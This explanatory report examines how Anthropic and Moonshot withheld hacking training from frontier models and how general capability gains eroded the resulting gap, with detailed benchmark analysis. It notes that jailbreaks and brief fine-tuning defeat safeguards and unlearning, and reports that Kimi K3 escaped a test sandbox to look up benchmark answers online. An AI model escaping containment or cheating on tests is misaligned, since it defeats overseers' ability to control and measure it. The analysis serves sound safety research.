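# Withholding training on hazardous skills in frontier AI models, and how general capability gains erode the gap

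## What does it mean to withhold training on a hazardous skill, and why do it?

Some AI developers leave hacking out of a new model's training, hoping to keep the model weak at it. The model still turns out to be better at hacking than its predecessor.

In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced that it had intentionally kept cyber tasks out of the new model's training, but that the model had still improved substantially on them. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still outperformed its predecessor at finding and exploiting software flaws.

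Both companies withheld training on a hazardous skill, meaning they tried to keep a model weak at that skill by controlling what it trained on, while improving it at everything else. A hazardous skill is an ability that could help cause serious harm, which here mainly means offensive hacking and work on biological or chemical weapons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) call the wider goal "capability shaping", which they define as selectively reducing undesired capabilities without harming desired ones.

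### How a model picks up a hazardous skill

A large language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set in stages. The model can learn a hazardous skill at any stage.

In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text (a token) across an enormous body of writing. Anthropic (2026), in the model reports on its Transparency Hub, says it trained its recent models on public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. A collection that broad will contain vulnerability reports, security blogs and virology papers even if nobody meant to include them. Rathi and Radford write that models acquire capabilities "essentially indiscriminately" in pretraining, and very little text can be enough. They recall that GPT-2, an early model from 2019, was trained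 on English documents containing occasional French phrases, and that its developers could still get basic French from it.

Mid-training comes next, a shorter stage that uses selected data to strengthen chosen abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their research models on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion more, with a larger share of instructive and domain-specific material. A developer who wants a model to program better will put a lot of code and writing about code into this stage, and some of that writing concerns how code breaks. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found cyber-related content in its mid-training data and vulnerability-research tasks in its reinforcement-learning environments, both of which had ended up there in the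 ordinary course of development.

Those environments are part of post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. In some post-training, developers show the model good answers, including polite refusals. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts automatically scored tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Developers use it because long sequences of planning, tool use and correction are rare in natural text. They can train a hazardous skill at this stage deliberately, through tasks that reward a working attack, or accidentally, when a large batch of coding tasks includes some security research.

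How much each training stage contributes to a model's capabilities is not settled. Rathi and Radford hold that pretraining supplies the capabilities and post-training only brings them out in a usable form. This seems truer of factual knowledge than of the ability to work through a forty-step task, and the difference matters when a developer decides at which stage to withhold training.

### Omission, data removal and differential reduction

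Omission, the weakest form of withholding, means that the developer adds no training tasks aimed at the hazardous skill and leaves the general data as it is. Anthropic describes doing this for Opus 5. Omission takes the least work because nobody has to search the data, but the model is still trained on whatever internet text about the subject that data includes. Anthropic's statement about Opus 5 concerns cyber tasks and does not imply that the model's training data contained no exploits.

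Data removal, or filtering, goes further. The developer finds material about the hazardous skill and removes it, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. To do this, the developer has to decide what counts as hacking material and build a tool to find it. O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered for biology that could help with weapons, used a list of keywords and, in some versions, a small classifier to recheck the documents the list flagged. Any such tool will miss some hazardous material and remove some harmless text.

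Differential reduction is Anthropic's phrase for lowering one capability during training relative to the others. The company experimented with this for the hacking skills of Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model in the same line. The phrase doesn't specify a method, so a developer could remove data, train against the skill directly, or do both. Differential reduction has the most ambitious aim of the three approaches, because omission and removal only limit what the model sees, without targeting a particular level of skill. How much it reduces the skill in practice depends on the method used.

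### One request, three responses

People easily confuse withholding with two other measures. Safeguards block use of a skill the model may still have. Unlearning is an attempt to erase a skill the model has already learned.

Suppose a user describes a known flaw in a widely used program and asks for a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never allowed.

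A model with safeguards may be able to write an exploit even when the user gets a refusal or a substitute answer. For example, Anthropic's latest pair of models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable is broadly available. Its classifiers (small models that screen requests and answers) catch requests for exploits, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Organisations that pass a verification programme can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards designed to permit security work. The same request could therefore fail on Fable and succeed on Mythos, even though both use the same weights.

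After unlearning, the model would try to answer but produce a broken response. Circuit breaking, one of the methods O'Brien and colleagues tested, trains the model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful material and to process harmless material as before. But the skill often remains in the model. Rathi and Radford cite several studies in which a few steps of further training defeated current unlearning methods, and conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

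A model trained without the hazardous skill would also attempt the task, because withholding does not train it to refuse. If withholding has worked, the attempt fails because the model never practised this kind of task or never read the relevant material, and rewording the request does not help. The attempt may still succeed if the model is a good enough programmer in general.

Developers can combine these measures. Opus 5 had no training on cyber tasks, and it also has classifiers that let it look for vulnerabilities in source code but block penetration testing and exploit generation. An ordinary user who asks for an exploit is blocked, so they can't tell how well the model could have written one. Testers have to switch the safeguards off to find out.

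### The argument for withholding

The case for withholding has three premises:

1. Safeguards can fail, and anyone who holds a model's open weights can strip them out.
2. No prompt can unlock a skill that the model never learned.
3. Developers can separate the hazardous skill from the useful ones around it, and so keep it out without losing the rest.

Safeguards have repeatedly failed. Users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse, and Rathi and Radford note that even classifiers on hosted models have fallen to jailbreaks that took few resources to find. Still, the developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair a classifier quickly. With open weights, which anyone can download, run and retrain, the developer loses most of that control and cannot recall copies already in circulation. O'Brien and colleagues report that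 several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo the existing methods for making open models resist tampering.

Sometimes a model has few effective safeguards to strip. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models, assessed the hacking abilities of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, which the company was about to release with open weights. The trade outlet Forkast reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations, and that it completed an entire simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The premise about safeguards therefore applies most strongly to open models, and a company like Moonshot has more reason to withhold training on hazardous skills than one that keeps its weights private.

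A prompt cannot unlock a skill the model never learned, but it can supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which lacked dangerous biological knowledge, could still use it when it appeared in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had fetched it. A person with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power can also try to teach the model the skill. Withholding training can therefore make misuse harder but cannot rule it out, and the filtering experiments are largely attempts to measure how much harder it becomes.

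The disputed premise is that the hazardous skill can be separated from useful ones. It contains two claims. The first, about data, is that a filter can separate hazardous material from the rest. This is difficult because unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that discards whole documents also loses good text. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens for this reason.

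A model might learn to hack even if a developer removed every sentence about hacking from its training data, because it could piece the skill together from what remained. In one example from the Opus 5 announcement, the model was given a real bug in a popular open-source package manager, traced it to its root cause and fixed an edge case that the community's own patch had missed. Finding a way to break into that software would take much the same ability. In the technical report on Opus 5, Anthropic says general capability gains are the likely explanation for whatever cyber skill the model has.

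There is also evidence that skills can be separated. Opus 5 nearly matched Anthropic's stronger Mythos 5 at finding flaws but stayed well behind it at turning them into attacks. In small research models, filtering the training data removed medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. It is unclear how much of a given skill can be separated from a model's other abilities, and whether that separation lasts as models improve.

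### General capability, intended gap and spillover

To answer that, one has to keep three quantities distinct.

General capability is broad ability in coding, reasoning and long tasks. Developers usually summarise it with an average or index over many benchmarks. On the capability index that Anthropic uses, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 169.12 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 167.93. A single score like this does not measure how strong a model is at any particular skill.

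The intended gap is the shortfall in the hazardous skill that withholding causes, compared with the same model trained without withholding. Write F for the score that the new model would get on a hacking test after full training, and W for its score when the developer has withheld the hacking material:

intended gap = F − W

Spillover is improvement in the hazardous skill that comes from training on other things. If P is the predecessor's score on the same test, then W − P is a rough first estimate of it. The estimate could be too high if some hacking material slipped past the filter, or too low if the predecessor had hacking practice that the new model lacks.

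If a model scores 60 on hacking, its successor scores 80 with withholding, and a fully trained version of the successor scores 90, the intended gap is 10 points, even though the successor gained 20 points over its predecessor. A model that hacks better than the last one therefore does not show that withholding failed. Moonshot reported a gap of this kind, with K3.1 Pro scoring 81.0% and a similar version without the measures scoring 90.5%, though nobody outside the company has verified the result. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is not equivalent, because they are different models whose scores could differ for reasons unrelated to withholding.

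The gap also doesn't show whether the remaining skill is low enough to be safe. A ten-point gap may matter a great deal if only the higher-scoring model can complete an attack, but hardly at all if both models can.

### Why hacking and biology differ as targets

Hacking depends heavily on reasoning about code and, increasingly, on staying effective over long tasks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, credits K3's lead over earlier open models to reliability over long sessions as well as technical ability. K3 kept track of its progress in an attack, read the output of its tools correctly, recovered from failed approaches and turned partial findings into verified results more consistently than GLM-5.2, another open model. Developers want all of these abilities in an ordinary coding assistant, and filtering out the text that teaches a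 model to recover from failed approaches, for example, would ruin the product.

Work on biological weapons depends more on specialised knowledge than hacking does. O'Brien and colleagues used a harmless stand-in for that knowledge, a test covering subjects such as virology and laboratory technique. Many of the answers are facts that somebody had to observe in an experiment, and a model cannot easily deduce them from good general training. If the training data leaves out the documents that report these facts, the model may well not know them, so data removal is more likely to work here.

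Anthropic distinguishes between helping someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon and helping to develop a new one, which takes rare expertise and judgment, though the difference is one of degree. Anthropic's recent models fall short of helping to develop new weapons partly because they struggle with long, open-ended research. This is a weakness in general capability, which developers are working hard to fix for reasons unrelated to weapons.

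## What happened when Anthropic left cyber training out of its Opus models?

Anthropic started holding back the hacking skills of its Opus models in April 2026, just after another of its models proved far better at writing exploits than anything the company had built before.

That model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages, and Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model wrote 181 working exploits and partly succeeded in 29 more attempts.

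Anthropic said in April that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to do this, and that the skill had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. UK AISI came to a similar view when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on its tests. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress. On that view, each new Opus model would also be better at hacking unless Anthropic prevented it.

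### From Opus 4.7 to Sonnet 5

Anthropic first tried differential reduction on Claude Opus 4.7, later in April. The company did not estimate how well the model would have done without it. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 succeeded 48.6% of the time on UK AISI's hardest set of isolated hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The reduction could explain Opus 4.7's lower score, but so could the model being somewhat weaker overall, so these results are little evidence of whether the method worked.

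Claude Opus 4.8 followed in May. Its *System Card* (2026), the technical report Anthropic publishes with a model, is dated 28 May. Two months later, when it announced Opus 5, Anthropic disclosed that it had intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

In May, Opus 4.8 was only slightly behind Mythos Preview in general capability. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* puts Opus 4.8 at 155.5 and Mythos Preview at 158.3 on Anthropic's capability index, and the two within a point of each other on a set of graduate-level science questions. Opus 4.8 was much further behind at writing exploits. It produced a full exploit in 8.8% of its attempts on Firefox, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. It was also well behind at finding flaws. On OSS-Fuzz, a test in which the model has to find flaws for itself, it got some result on 38.5% of targets, compared with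 76.7% for Mythos Preview.

In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it described as far better than Opus 4.8 at skills like exploit development but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Sonnet 5, a cheaper model released at the end of the month, was weaker at hacking than Opus 4.8.

### How Opus 5 scored

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports results from five hacking tests that Anthropic ran with safeguards off, and a sixth set of results from UK AISI.

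Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz evaluation is named after a Google project that feeds malformed input to open-source programs to find bugs. The evaluation gives the model about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects, all fully patched, with no hint about where a flaw might be. A crash that corrupts the program's memory scores 0.2, and taking control of what the program does next scores the full 1.0.

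On the same 830 or so entry points, Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% and Mythos 5 on 80%. Opus 5 earned the top score, for a complete takeover, on 4 of them and Mythos 5 on 13, which is still fewer than 2%.

The Firefox 147 test gives each new model a set of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in that version of the browser, which Anthropic sorted into 50 categories. The model has to work out which crashes are useful and build an exploit from one of them. It gets five tries per category, or 250 in all. Opus 5 produced 131 full exploits, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8 and 221 for Mythos 5. The test leaves out several of Firefox's defences, including the sandbox, a barrier that confines code from a web page, so even a full exploit in the test would not compromise an ordinary user's browser.

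ExploitBench tests models on V8, the equivalent engine in Chrome, with its defences switched on. The model receives 41 known flaws, together with the patches that fix them, and earns credit for each of 16 steps between reaching the flaw and running code of its choice. Anthropic ran every model on each flaw five times without prompting it to continue, and five more times with an automatic prompt to keep going if it gave up early. Opus 5 averaged 9.62 steps without the prompt and 10.14 with it. With the prompt, Mythos 5 averaged 10.80, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 and Sonnet 5 averaged 4.18. Across each model's 410 runs, Opus 5 reached the last step 99 times, Mythos 5 132 times, Opus 4.8 twice and Sonnet 5 never.

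ExploitGym, which researchers at UC Berkeley built with several universities and AI companies, is the largest of the tests. It contains 869 real flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into unauthorised code execution. Anthropic says Opus 5 approaches Mythos 5 when each attempt is limited to two hours. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that the gap widens when the limit is six hours. The scores deserve some caution because a model checks whether each exploit used the intended flaw, and Anthropic used the model under test to check its own work.

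The remaining in-house test, CyScenarioBench, measures whether a model can conduct a cyber operation from start to finish. Irregular, the security company that assessed Kimi K3, built it from real incidents, with simulated networks, monitoring that responds to intruders, and fictional employees who vary in how careful they are. Anthropic used nine of its challenges. Mythos 5 succeeded in 47.0% of its attempts, Opus 5 in 33.7%, Opus 4.8 in 24.4% and Sonnet 5 in 3.3%. Each challenge accounts for about 11 points, so the 13.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 amounts to little more than one challenge.

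The table shows the main results. The last column, calculated from Anthropic's figures, gives the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, top scores (about 830 targets) | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits (250 tries) | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
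| ExploitBench, full exploits (410 runs) | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Because Anthropic left cyber tasks out of the training of both Opus models, the difference between them is a better estimate of spillover than most comparisons with a predecessor. Opus 4.8 had no specific hacking training that could hide part of the improvement. The improvement was large, with six times as many Firefox exploits and about fifty times as many on ExploitBench.

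General capability probably explains most of the improvement, but Opus 5's general training data runs to May 2026 and may include information about a few of the Firefox 147 and V8 flaws. Mozilla had patched the Firefox flaws by then, and some of the V8 flaws were years old. CyScenarioBench is less open to this problem because Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private. Opus 5 improved on that benchmark too, though by much less.

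By July, less than four months after Mythos Preview, Opus 5 had roughly matched it on ExploitBench, one of the hardest exploit tests, even though Anthropic had not trained Opus 5 on cyber tasks. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 steps on its own and 9.90 with nudges, slightly below Opus 5 in both cases. The conditions may have differed, since Anthropic gave Opus 5 a longer time limit than the benchmark's default. Mythos Preview stayed ahead on full Firefox exploits, at 70.8% to 52.4%.

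### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

According to Anthropic's summary of these results, Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but falls well short at exploiting them.

Finding a flaw means noticing that a program does something its author did not intend. A model might read the code and spot a missing check, or try strange inputs until something crashes. It can make many attempts with little effort, and a crash immediately shows that one has worked. Developers do much the same when they look for bugs in their own software.

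An exploit has to make a program do something specific, whereas a crash usually just stops it. The attacker has to turn the crash into a reliable way to read or change the program's memory, and then into control over what the program runs. Modern browsers have several layers of defence meant to prevent this. Each step of the attack depends on the one before, so a model that can do most of the steps still ends up without a usable exploit.

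On ExploitBench, Anthropic found that every language model tested could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any further progress inside V8's sandbox. Breaking out of the sandbox was the next big obstacle. Exploitation takes longer to come back than bug finding, for reasons covered in the discussion of spillover below.

The OSS-Fuzz results may overstate how far Opus 5 has caught up at finding flaws. Mythos Preview scored above zero on 76.7% of targets, Opus 5 on 79.4% and Mythos 5 on 80%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives 78.7% for Mythos 5.1, which writes exploits much better than the other three. These four models differ widely in strength but scored within four points of one another, so the test has probably hit a ceiling. Some of the patched programs may have no flaw left that any of these models could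 reach. Opus 5 certainly improved a great deal on Opus 4.8, but a harder test might still separate it from Mythos 5.

Anthropic also cites Firefox 147 as evidence about finding vulnerabilities, because Opus 5 earned at least partial credit in 87.2% of tries and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. This uses "finding" loosely, since the model is given the crashes at the start and gets partial credit for gaining some control over the processor, which is already a step towards an exploit. If anything, the result suggests that Opus 5 was good at the early steps of exploitation but often failed to complete the exploit.

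The exploitation figures should also be read with caution. The OSS-Fuzz gap of 4 against 13 is a difference of nine targets. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about one time in twenty. The Firefox percentages depend heavily on a few easy bugs. In hugobowne's *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, removing the two easiest bugs cuts that model's rate of full exploits to 4.4%, though it still makes some progress in 85.2% of tries. Anthropic's report on Opus 5 has no such breakdown, so the gap of 90 exploits between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could be due to how reliably each model picked out a couple of favourable bugs.

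Even so, Opus 5 scored below Mythos 5 on every exploit test Anthropic ran, and noise probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

UK AISI, by contrast, judged an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It tested the model on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a corporate network, Opus 5 succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. On a similar range with basic defences added, it got as far as step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, although it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. On the third, which simulates an industrial control system, it completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to have finished that range.

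These findings are compatible with Anthropic's. UK AISI's ranges contain weaknesses common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. A model can get through by linking known weaknesses and may never need to write a new exploit against a well-defended browser. UK AISI cautions that its ranges have no active defenders and that the model starts with network access. With those caveats, it concluded that Opus 5 can attack small businesses with weak security. Opus 5's relative weakness at browser exploits does little to protect such businesses.

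### Did leaving out cyber training cause the gap?

Anthropic offers a cause for the improvement but does not explicitly say that leaving out cyber training caused the gap in exploit writing. Many readers still took the gap as a result of that choice, and SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic frames it as "a deliberate outcome".

There is a decent case that leaving out cyber training made Opus 5 worse at writing exploits. Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos 5 in general. thezvi gives its score on Anthropic's index as 162.1, slightly above the 161 of Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, a set of difficult engineering tasks. Since Opus 5 was still much worse at writing exploits, something specific to that skill seems to have held it back, and the missing training is an obvious candidate. Opus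 4.8, which was also trained without cyber tasks, had shown the same pattern against Mythos Preview. Both Opus models trailed the Mythos models most at exploit writing, the part of hacking that ordinary programming involves least.

But Mythos 5 is a different model, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how different. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's size, architecture, training data or training methods. thezvi accepts that the omission was part of the reason but suspects that size matters too. On this view, a bigger model gains most on the longest and most complex tasks, so a smaller one can match it on everyday work and still fall behind on those tasks. An average over many benchmarks could easily obscure such a difference. For instance, Opus 4.8 nearly matched Mythos Preview on the index but scored 69.2% against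 77.8% on a demanding software engineering test.

The biology results support the size explanation. Anthropic says that Opus 5 also remains behind Mythos 5 in biology research, especially on long tasks that the model carries out alone, but does not mention withholding biology training in the announcement. Exploit writing is also long, difficult work, so Opus 5 may be weaker at it for the same reason. The ExploitGym results support this explanation too, since Mythos 5 made better use of the extra four hours.

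Mythos Preview is even harder to fit into this account. It produced full Firefox exploits about eight times as often as Opus 4.8. If Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, then neither model had dedicated training, and such training cannot explain the difference between them.

Anthropic could answer that "not explicitly trained" and "intentionally avoided" describe different things. Coding tasks may include some security problems even when a developer pays no attention to hacking, as Moonshot discovered when it searched its own training material. A developer that avoids the subject might keep those problems out, so Mythos Preview could have had incidental practice that Opus 4.8 lacked. This is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't published enough about either model's training for anyone to check it.

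Anthropic has not published a comparison of any Opus model trained with and without cyber tasks, though Moonshot did so for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the effect of omitting those tasks from Opus 5's training is unknown. The omission probably accounts for some of the difference of 90 Firefox exploits between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but the Mythos Preview comparison suggests that a large gap can open without such an omission.

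### After July

The gap widened at first. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one new model, and its *System Card* compares Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 produced 245 full Firefox exploits in 250 tries, compared with 131 for Opus 5. It also completed 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, compared with 99, and earned 17 top scores on OSS-Fuzz, compared with 4. The two models were still about equal at finding flaws, with Mythos 5.1 slightly lower.

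Claude Opus 5.5 closed the gap three weeks later, when it came out on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it meets or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the document. In 60 days, Opus models had gone from well behind on exploit writing to at least level, even though the comparison model was stronger than before.

*Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of a set of multi-stage cyber operations. The article doesn't name the test, but the description fits CyScenarioBench, on which Opus 5 solved 33.7% and Mythos 5 solved 47.0%. If it is the same test, Opus 5.5 doubled its predecessor's score. The cheaper Sonnet 5.5 scored 46.1%, up from 3.3% for Sonnet 5 and close to Mythos 5's score from the summer.

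The implications for withholding depend on whether Anthropic was still leaving cyber training out of Opus 5.5, which is unclear. In the executive summary of the Opus 5 report, the paragraph on hacking began by stating that Anthropic had not specifically trained the model for cyber tasks. The matching paragraph for Opus 5.5 contains no such statement. Anthropic may have continued the practice and not thought it worth repeating the statement, or it may have dropped the practice.

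If Anthropic continued to leave out cyber training for Opus 5.5, then general progress closed the exploit gap in a single release, which would be strong evidence that omission delays hazardous skills only briefly. thezvi had predicted something like this in July, writing that staying Opus-sized and leaving out cyber training "won't work for long". General capability did rise quickly over the same period. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the model on a par with Fable 5.1 for most work and about seven points above Opus 5 on the company's capability index. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that one early tester had it audit and repair a 200,000-line codebase in under three hours, where Opus 5 had needed more than twenty. A model that can keep such a large job on track has most of the abilities that exploit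 writing requires.

If Anthropic had resumed training on cyber tasks, the result would be almost no evidence of how long the effect of an omission lasts. It would be some evidence that the omission had been working, since the gap would have closed as soon as Anthropic ended it. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about the strategy, and a brief statement from Anthropic about how it trained Opus 5.5 would help a lot in deciding between them.

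Opus 5.5 has matched a Mythos-class model at exploit writing, which weakens the idea that size alone kept the Opus models behind. But Anthropic has not disclosed the size of either model, and the product name "Opus" doesn't imply a fixed number of parameters.

None of this means that Opus 5.5 has reached Tier 2, the more serious of Anthropic's two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model could run whole operations alone and develop new kinds of attack. In September Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and said it was getting closer to Tier 2. The company sees no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities.

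Anthropic's safeguards changed as the gap closed. When it released Opus 5, Anthropic expected the model's classifiers to step in around 85% less often than Fable 5's. For Opus 5.5, it kept the same policy on what to block but temporarily widened the safety margin against jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers still stop some harmless requests. Help Net Security reports that most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 now go to Opus 4.8, one of the two models that Anthropic says it avoided training on cyber tasks. Opus 4.8 completed 2 of the 410 ExploitBench runs.

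Haiku 5.5, the small, inexpensive model in the same family, followed in October. It completed 4 of 410 runs in a test on V8 flaws, according to Help Net Security, roughly matching Opus 4.8's performance in May.

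## What did Moonshot find when it removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro?

Unlike Anthropic, Moonshot measured what withholding did to its model. On the company's own exploit-writing test, removing hacking material from training cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from 90.5% to 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3%.

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. On the Kimi blog, the company describes it as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas at once. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the fullest account of the model's hacking skills, which rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up post-training. The company traced the rise to the security material in its mid-training data and reinforcement-learning tasks. Before releasing the weights, it removed that material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

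The hacking data was included by accident, so the model that scored 90.5% had only incidental practice. A model deliberately trained to write exploits might have scored higher. The measured effect of removing the data may therefore be smaller than the difference between avoiding the subject and teaching it.

It is unclear how far back in training the removal went. Mid-training normally comes before post-training, yet K3.1 Pro starts from K3, a finished model. Moonshot may have put K3 through another round of mid-training on cleaned data, or it may have redone the original round. If it added a round, K3.1 Pro still has whatever K3 learned about hacking in the original one. Either way, K3.1 Pro has what K3 learned in pretraining, and it is also unclear whether Moonshot filtered the pretraining data.

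### The test

Moonshot's test, xdev-bench-hard, uses recently disclosed flaws in real software. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* names three of the targets: the Linux kernel, Node.js (which runs JavaScript on servers) and JavaScriptCore (the engine inside Apple's Safari browser). The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to get the program to run code of the model's choosing. It has three attempts at each problem and solves it if any attempt succeeds.

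Because of the hint, the test mostly measures how well a model exploits flaws, and much less how well it finds them. The programs' defences are switched on, which makes the test more realistic in that respect than Anthropic's Firefox 147 test. The flaws are recent, so a model is less likely to have read about them in training, but a model with internet access could still look up an answer during the test. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, recalls that K3 escaped a test sandbox in August and went online to find a benchmark's answers. Moonshot has not published the problems, so outsiders can't check for this.

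The company's chart also includes two rival Chinese models with open weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. The table below gives the scores for all five models, with GLM-5.3's taken from IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The last column is a guess at the number of problems behind each percentage.

| Model | Score | Problems solved, if the test has 21 |
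|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

All five percentages are multiples of 1/21, so the test probably has 21 problems, though it could have 42 or 63, or the pattern could be a coincidence. If so, removing the hacking data lowered K3.1 Pro's score by only two problems, from one above DeepSeek's model to one below it.

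### How much of the improvement survived

Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have improved on K3 by 57.2 points:

90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2

The released model improved by 47.7 points, and the remaining 9.5 points are the intended gap:

81.0 − 33.3 = 47.7
90.5 − 81.0 = 9.5

So 83% of the improvement survived the removal and 17% did not.

These shares weight every percentage point equally, which is questionable near the top of a test. A model that already solves nine problems in ten has only the hardest ones left, so gaining another point takes more skill than it would in the middle of the range. Also, if the unfiltered version could have solved problems harder than any on the test, its score won't reflect that, and removing the hacking data will look less effective than it was.

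Statisticians often handle this by converting percentages to log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so for a score p:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, doubling the odds counts as the same improvement whether a model starts at 30% or 90%. K3's odds on the test were 0.5, the released model's about 4.3 and the unfiltered version's about 9.5. The logarithms are −0.69, 1.45 and 2.25. The full rise is 2.95, of which 2.14 (about 73%) survived the filtering and 0.80 (about 27%) did not.

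Allowing three attempts also narrows the gap between the scores. If all the problems were equally hard and the attempts were independent, which is unrealistic, an 81.0% chance of at least one success in three attempts would correspond to a 43% chance on a single attempt, and 90.5% would correspond to 54%.

| Scale | K3 | Released | Without the removal | Share of rise that survived | Share removed |
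|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 33.3 | 81.0 | 90.5 | 83% | 17% |
| Log-odds | −0.69 | 1.45 | 2.25 | 73% | 27% |
| Single attempt (estimate) | 13% | 43% | 54% | 72% | 28% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, which sounds much more impressive than a loss of 9.5 points but describes the same result. If the removal lowered the log-odds of a model scoring 50% by the same amount, its score would fall to about 31%, a loss of 19 points.

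The best scale depends on the question. The 81.0% is the most useful figure for how many of these exploits the released model can write. The log-odds are a better guide to how much skill the removal took away, and they suggest a somewhat larger effect than Moonshot's headline figures imply. Still, most of the improvement survived on every scale.

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about three months after K3. If hacking ability had risen steadily over that time, the missing 17% to 27% would amount to a delay of two to four weeks. Progress probably wasn't steady, so this is only a rough estimate.

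### How solid is the gap?

If the test does have 21 problems, a two-problem gap is weak evidence that the removal had any effect. If the two versions were equally good and their results were independent, the filtered version would still finish two or more problems behind about one time in three. By the same calculation, the jump from K3's 7 problems to the released model's 17 would happen by chance less than one time in 400. Moonshot's figures therefore leave little doubt that hacking ability rose despite the removal, but they are much weaker evidence of how much the removal held it back.

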